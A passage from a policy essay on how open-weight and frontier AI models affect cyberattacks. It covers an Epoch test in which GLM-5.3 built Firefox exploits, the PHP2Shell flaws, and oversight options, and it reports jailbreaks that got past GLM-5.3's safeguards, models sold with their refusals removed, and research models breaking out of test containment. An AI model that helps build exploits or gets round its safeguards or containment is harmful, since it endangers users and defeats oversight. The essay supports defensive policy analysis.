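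But he was pricing a Mythos-sized model, and GLM-5.3 is smaller yet came close to Mythos at producing working attacks. KIberblick says it needs at least 217 gigabytes, which would fit on two H200s, although heavy compression may make a model less capable. GLM-5.3 also arrived sooner than Lambert had hoped. He had welcomed a delay of six to 18 months between a closed lab having an ability and an open-weight model matching it, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The delay by Lambert's measure was somewhat longer, because Anthropic must have had its model for some time before announcing it.

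Attackers may not need to rent a machine or retrain a model to get one that complies with their requests. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, links to two companies, Abliteration.ai and Morph, that openly offer access to models with their refusals removed. The companies can still see what their customers ask for, which may deter careful criminals.

### Turning Firefox fixes into exploits

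Epoch AI, a research group, tested how well an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap in Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Firefox's maker, Mozilla, labels security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements to avoid revealing the flaws (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*).

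For each Firefox release, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a copy of the browser, some simple tools and the information public on release day. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version. It then worked alone. It identified which changes concerned security, chose the flaws to use and built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything beyond opening the page.

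The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. Running Saxe's eight H200s for 12 to 48 hours would cost between $400 and $1,600 at the price per chip used above, so an attacker with a private machine might pay about the same.

The model carried out the attacks without help, but people had done a lot of work beforehand. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six releases. A criminal could skip some of this, since he has no reason to keep the experiment offline, but he would still have to get a set-up working. The $1,000 is the cost of another attack once the set-up works.

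Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosted services, so a provider could have stopped them. They presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider refused or blocked anything, including Z.ai, which advertises systems that screen risky requests. Anthropic's tests suggest this wasn't an isolated result. In those tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

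The six successes are not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the public fixes with the same unpublished flaw. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. That should make further attacks harder, and a new experiment on Firefox 159 would show whether GLM-5.3 can find a replacement. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome and failed. They think better instructions or a stronger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, might succeed.

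A real attacker would still have to put the page online and get Firefox users to visit it while the exploit worked. Firefox now ships updates every week. If the next update contains the fix, an exploit that takes 12 to 48 hours to build would work for another 5 to 6.5 days, or longer against people who update late. The attacker would also have to decide which files to take, use any stolen logins before the victim or the service notices, and make money from the theft.

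Lambert cites the experiment as an example of how several conditions must be met before anyone is harmed. He is right, but criminals have been luring people to malicious pages and selling stolen passwords for years, and the model did the part that most of them could not do. This makes the experiment the best evidence so far that an open-weight model has removed a real obstacle, though it doesn't show that any criminal has taken advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November that attacks on the patch gap will probably increase as open-weight models improve, and that phones and internet routers have such gaps too. They make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

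### What people predicted in April

People who warned about Mythos in April made different predictions. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that abilities like Mythos's would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued that Mythos would give attackers zero-days for practically all software and that "It would be chaos". On 10 April Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model, "it would be an actual disaster".

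Lambert answered in early October, when GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month. He saw little evidence that much had changed. Even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear rise in incidents, but one that "looks more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He added that the people raising the alarm had in effect predicted that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure, a claim that events could prove false.

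Wiblin and Mowshowitz did not quite say that in the statements Lambert later collected. They were describing what attackers could do with Mythos in April, when few defenders had used it. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, the defenders in Project Glasswing had had almost five months and, according to Fasano and colleagues, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A quiet September therefore can't show that a leak in April would have been harmless. It is stronger evidence if defenders made poor use of their head start, because attackers in September then faced much the same software as in April. In VulnCheck's count, few of Anthropic's open-source findings were marked as fixed, which gives Lambert some support, though large companies seem to have done better.

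Anthropic's warning is harder to test. Its first half came true by the end of August, but no outcome could disprove the claim that the effects "could" be severe.

On 30 October, after a month of alarming news, Lambert largely stood by his October essay but wrote that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He thought he should have defined "fine", and was no longer sure it was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. After critics told him that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, he checked and still thought Wiblin's and Anthropic's language was exaggerated, though he considered Mowshowitz's more reasonable. He also noted that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

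He lowered his confidence more than he changed his forecast. But the claim that society will muddle through with some harm is harder to disprove than the claim that little has changed. It is also close to what the more careful warnings said in April.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The news that unsettled Lambert included PHP2Shell, the pair of flaws that PHP fixed in an emergency release on 21 October. *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that the flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server, and that the US National Security Agency issued an urgent warning. Serious flaws in GitLab and other products were disclosed at about the same time, and people began to call the month "Black October".

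An OpenAI model uncovered the problem in PHP, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers used both OpenAI and Google models in their audits. But the problem went back to the 2024 audit of PHP. A small team of maintainers knew about it, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). They left the bugs alone because nobody could see how to exploit them, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). In 2026, researchers at Calif built working exploits with some help from AI, which showed that the bugs were dangerous.

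Some attackers were ready to exploit the flaws before most websites had the fix, although OpenAI may be right in saying that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. Amazon also saw some exploitation before the flaws became public. Whittaker infers that a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

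After 21 October, attackers had much the same opportunity that Epoch had tested with Firefox. The fix was public, millions of servers did not have it yet, and GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for nearly eight weeks. If attackers needed only a cheap model, break-ins should have followed within days.

The internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. *PHP exploitation moves at slower-than-expected pace, but millions remain at risk* (Jones, 2026) reported much the same the next day. By 26 October, attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,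 but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK).

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed figures, which come from the company's network of decoys. In the week to 28 October, GreyNoise recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses and confirmed two successes, both from the same address. The intruder made each server contact his own machine and then wait five seconds, apparently to check that the exploit had worked. The proportion of attempts that succeeded depends on how many of the decoys were vulnerable, so it can't be used as a success rate for real websites.

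The same day, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government. The officials' reassurance on 22 October had covered only the first day or so. Still, this was a targeted operation, not the wave of mass hacking that many people had feared. Whittaker, who had also expected such a wave, wrote on 30 October that it had not come.

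Some of the disruption did not require a successful attack. Banks in Japan went offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their websites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). Lambert mentions a report that incident responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system was working. The strain is also a harm that a count of successful break-ins would not include.

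The episode gives Lambert some support, because two months after GLM-5.3's release, flaws in most of the web did not lead to a catastrophe. But the damage may also have been limited because the flaws were hard to exploit and the researchers had spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts before telling the public. Whittaker thinks this secrecy probably saved many servers and that we might be less lucky next time. If he is right, the episode supports giving defenders a head start more than it shows that open weights are harmless.

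No one has publicly established whether the attackers used a model, or which one. A skilled state-linked group might have written the exploit without one. The researchers who reported the flaws were the ones using the closed models, so the models' part in the discovery isn't evidence that closed models are a source of attacks.

The damage may also not be over. Many servers still lacked the fix at the end of October, and Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported on 23 November that another flaw had reopened the same line of attack. Intruders can also keep their access after the victim makes the obvious repair, as Wes (2026) points out in *Cascading Trust Failures* about two other October compromises, of ConnectWise's cloud backup service and of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. At the end of October, thieves were suspected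 of taking billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert gives that case little weight because criminals were robbing crypto companies long before they had capable AI.

### What each side would have to show by the end of 2027

The April warnings had no deadline. By the end of 2027, GLM-5.3 will have been available to download for 16 months and Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost 14, which should be enough time for attackers to build the supporting software and test it.

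Wiblin's word "disaster" would be justified only if attackers did damage on a scale that earlier tools had not produced, such as shutting down payments or hospitals across a country for days. Such an attack would count against open weights in particular only if investigators also found that the attackers ran a downloaded model and could not have done nearly as well without it. A disaster that began with a stolen Claude account would support fears about Mythos-level hacking but not about publishing weights.

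A large, lasting rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploit would be enough to count as Mowshowitz's "chaos" if open-weight models explained much of it. The number of disclosed flaws is a poor substitute, because it also rises when defenders use AI to search their own code.

Lambert's claim depends on the rise looking like an acceleration, so someone has to set in advance the largest rise that would count as one. Suppose there were 100 serious incidents in 2025 and the number had been growing by 20% a year. The old trend would give 144 in 2027. A count of 180 would fit Lambert's claim, but 500 would be too many. Testing the claim also requires investigators to recover enough attackers' files to tell which models they used. Otherwise, a lack of known cases could just mean that attackers with private models had hidden the evidence.

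Saxe's forecast has the earliest deadline. In June he expected a criminal market in privately run models, and he thought attackers would probably have their own breakthrough in automation before the end of 2026. The trade in other people's unprotected servers shows early signs of that market. Evidence of the breakthrough is less clear. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. "Open-source" may describe only the software around the model, so the case doesn't establish that the attackers ran the model themselves.

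Epoch's forecast about the patch gap may be the easiest to check, because software makers record when they publish a fix and when they ship it, and security companies often record the first attack. If attacks that exploit the gap are still rare at the end of 2027, when a new exploit costs $1,000 or less, either software makers will have closed the gap or attackers will have failed at a later step. If these attacks become common, investigators will still have to work out whether the attackers used downloaded or hosted models.

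## Whether overseeing a few developers lowers the total risk

Governments can watch a few frontier developers much more easily than they can watch everyone who has downloaded a model. But this oversight lowers the total risk only if somebody has the power to stop the developers from taking risks, and if the attackers they turn away don't do as much harm with another model.

### Who checks the frontier developers

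A company's own safety staff are closest to the problem and can stop a test within minutes, but they don't always do so. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the run continue.

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as self-regulation. The accord had no dates until December, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to some, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum standards for those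 controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The new internal teams will help only if they are able and willing to stop a test.

Britain's AISI and America's CAISI test open-weight models as well as closed ones. On 23 July they published joint test results showing that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't keep it from attacking a simulated network. Moonshot still released the model's weights on schedule four days later, and neither institute could have ordered it to wait.

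Testing also takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release would only be as effective as CAISI's capacity to do the testing. It counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that at this scale government testers could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. That is a good reason to start with these few developers, since a small agency could test their models.

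A June 2026 executive order set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call. The Next Web reported that summer that the reviews covered certain closed models and apparently no open ones. The companies may have been under more pressure to take part than "voluntary" suggests, since the government had just shown that it could take other measures.

### The June export controls

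The strongest action so far against a frontier developer's models relied on an export law. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable or Mythos, even inside the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had bypassed the models' guardrails. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. In a second letter, on 26 June, the department let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter guardrails.

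A government can therefore cut off attackers worldwide from a hosted model within days. But defenders also lost access, and businesses that had built the model into their work had to stop mid-task. The Commerce Department published no criteria for its decision. When Rep. Lieu's office announced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their models, it said Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law".

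Four days after the first letter, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Commerce could not have switched that model off. GLM-5.2 was much weaker than Mythos at writing exploits, so the order still kept the stronger capability from attackers. But American export law has never done much to restrict published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

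The June letters did nothing about test breaches either, because they governed who could use Anthropic's models, not how a developer contains a model during a test. The research model that led the July attack on Hugging Face had no customers whose access could be restricted. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies deploy their models, and the attack supports their argument.

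### The bills before Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December would give the US government firmer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors turned part of a much longer draft into a bill on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.

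| Bill | Who would test | Main demand on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet federal safety standards; accept liability for models' unintended actions against others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |

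The SAFE AI Act is best suited to addressing the test breaches. Its evaluators would examine a model before the company used it internally, and the liability rule would give Hugging Face a party to sue. The Act would go further than Thallam's proposal that companies report such incidents. But examining a model requires more tests, and the break-ins happened during tests. AISI's trouble with Mythos 5 in July shows that government testers need good containment too.

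Its main weakness is that most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Hashim and colleagues published their article, the delayed measures would have begun in June 2028. Until the end of 2027, oversight will probably consist of voluntary audits and reviews, tests by the two institutes, and whatever emergency powers the government has.

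A power to block releases could stop an American company from publishing weights. The thresholds would determine how many companies it covers. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for "focusing only on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. None of the three bills could stop a company in China from publishing a model there, and the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot.

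### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August, Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The company had rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model became better at building exploits than Z.ai had intended. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

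During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios also describes a new programme in which open-source maintainers could have a GLM model scan their code. Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 critical or high-severity. It admitted that it would have no control over what people did with GLM-5.3 once the weights were out. Before releasing them, it published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with the full model's 753 billion.

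The delay shows that an open-weight developer, like a closed one, can test a model and decide to delay its release. But Anthropic's researchers later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, so the extra work on those safeguards can't have achieved much. Two weeks is also very little time to repair a thousand serious flaws. The delay may matter most as a precedent, because a company that has agreed to wait two weeks might agree to wait longer for a more dangerous model.

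### When attackers switch models

If oversight works and the providers of closed models stop more attacks, a group that loses its access can give up, open another account and reword its requests, move to a less careful provider, or download a model and run it privately. There are signs of most of these responses in the known cases, but nobody knows how common each one is.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much switching from hosted to downloaded models would cancel the benefit of oversight. Suppose 2,000 groups use hosted models, 200 run downloaded models, and each group makes ten attempts a year. Providers stop 70% of the attempts made with hosted models, and 5% of the remaining attempts succeed. No provider stops attempts made with downloaded models, and 3% of those succeed. Each success does one unit of harm.

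*hosted: 2,000 × 10 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.30 = 300*

*self-run: 200 × 10 × 0.03 × 1 × 1 = 60*

Total harm is 360 units. Stricter monitoring then halves the share of hosted attempts that go unstopped, to 15%. If nobody switches, hosted harm falls to 150 units and the total to 210. A group that stays with its hosted model now does 0.075 units of harm a year, while one that switches to a downloaded model does 0.3. Each switch adds 0.225 units, so about 667 switches would cancel the 150-unit reduction.

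| Groups that switch (illustrative) | Hosted harm | Self-run harm | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| 200 | 135 | 120 | 255 |
| 667 | 100 | 260 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 360 | 435 |

So total harm still falls unless more than a third of the groups using hosted models switch to running their own. That many seem unlikely to switch, because each would have to set up a large model and the software around it, and researchers have not yet confirmed any attack run this way. On these assumptions, stricter monitoring would probably reduce total harm.

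Each switch adds more harm as open-weight models improve. If downloaded models also succeeded 5% of the time, each switch would add 0.425 units, and the break-even point would fall to about 353 groups, or 18%. The groups that switch may also be more capable than average, since they have to get a model running themselves. If they did twice as much harm as the average group on either kind of model, half as many switches would cancel the benefit. Companies that sell access to models with the refusals removed make switching easier for less capable groups.

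Moving to another host is less of a problem in this example. If the new host misses 30% of attempts, as the old one used to, the group does as much harm as it did before. Even if all 2,000 groups moved, the total would only return to 360. Oversight that pushes attackers to another company's servers can therefore fail to reduce harm, but it can increase the total harm if they move to their own machines instead.

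When OpenAI contains its models better during tests, no other developer's model escapes in their place. Overseeing how frontier developers contain their models therefore lowers the total risk even if criminals switch to other models, although test breaches have so far been a small part of that risk.

### Whom withholding a model delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Daniel Commey, July 2026, later updated) treats the same problem as a matter of time. Commey considers a developer that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and asks who would find a substitute first if the developer withheld the weights. Other people might steal a model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign release.

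He distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who will look for a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly attack when an AI model is easy to get. The defenders in his model are scattered software maintainers and organisations. In the baseline, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The average wait is one divided by the rate, or about 1.05 years for the attackers and 1.43 for the defenders.

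If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model gives the attackers an advantage in access. Publishing the weights helps most those who would otherwise have waited longest:

*average capability added at time t = usefulness × e^(−rate × t)*

In Commey's baseline, a model's usefulness is 1.10 for sophisticated attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With these figures, publication adds 0.47 to the defenders' average capability after one year, slightly more than the 0.43 it adds to the attackers'. But an opportunist who had no other way to get such a model gains almost its full usefulness, and there may be many opportunists.

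Commey compares four policies using a score that subtracts harm from benefits and adjusts for how soon each arrives. A less negative score is better. He tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of the inputs.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
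| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It did much better when there was a lot of opportunistic misuse. The score also counts benefits such as privacy and competition, so a policy can score best even if it leads to more cyberattacks. The baseline assumes that built-in safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse of open weights, which looks high now that people sell access to models that don't refuse requests.

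The model is more useful for judging a head start, such as a trusted-access programme or Z.ai's delay. A head start works only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

*chance of success = D ÷ (D + A) × (1 − e^(−(D + A) × length))*

Here *D* is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, and *A* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Commey's baseline sets *D* at 2.5 a year, so deployment takes about five months on average. A two-week head start then has about a 9% chance of success, and a five-month head start about 55%. Even an unlimited head start would reach only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. These figures are also illustrative, but they suggest that Z.ai's delay was too short to matter much unless its partners worked unusually fast.

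Commey doesn't claim to know the real rates, and he lists six things that the evidence leaves open:

- how soon sophisticated attackers can get an adequate substitute;
- how soon, and at what cost, different defenders can legally get one;
- how long defenders take to turn access into working protection;
- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defence comes from wider participation, and whether attack or defence makes cheaper use of a model;
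- how often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep their data private.

The first and fourth matter most for the switching example. Many attackers who lose access to a hosted model will probably switch to a downloaded one if they can quickly get one that is adequate.

### Which to act on first

Overseeing the frontier developers first is practical because governments know who they are and most of them are in one country. Governments can require them to contain their tests, keep logs and cut off abusive customers, and can reverse a rule that turns out badly. The worked example suggests that stricter monitoring would lower total harm at present, unless switching is much more common than the record indicates.

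The case for acting on open releases is that they cannot be undone. *Beyond the Binary* therefore recommends that developers open their models in stages, as they demonstrate that each step is safe, and argues that waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting could be a serious mistake. The permanence of a release is a strong reason to test every open-weight model beforehand and to hold back any that would give attackers new capabilities. It is a weaker reason once an equally good model is available to download, because delaying a release then mainly hurts defenders.

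The usual objection is that national limits would not bind foreign developers. Woodward and Rogoyski recall American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because people spread the methods through academic papers and open-source software. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained. If the United States banned open weights, attackers could still have GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, while defenders would lose American open-weight models.

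The comparison with encryption is limited because a good programmer could write encryption software from a published paper, whereas hardly anyone can afford to develop a leading AI model. Few companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and until they publish a model, they have as much control over it as Anthropic has over Mythos. National limits also matter when the domestic model is better than anything people can download from abroad. If an American developer planned to publish the weights of a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, an American rule could prevent a large increase in the capabilities available to attackers.

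The objection also applies to the policy of starting with closed developers. American rules on monitoring customers don't bind DeepSeek's hosted service, which the hacker in Zhuhai ended up using. Neither policy can fully work without China. China's rules for public AI services require security assessments in some cases, but they give it no way to recall copies of models held abroad. An expert quoted by The Next Web thinks those rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse.

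China could still restrict its developers' releases for its own reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it might do so if attackers used Chinese models against Chinese interests. The hacker in Zhuhai had already used DeepSeek to look for vulnerable systems in China.
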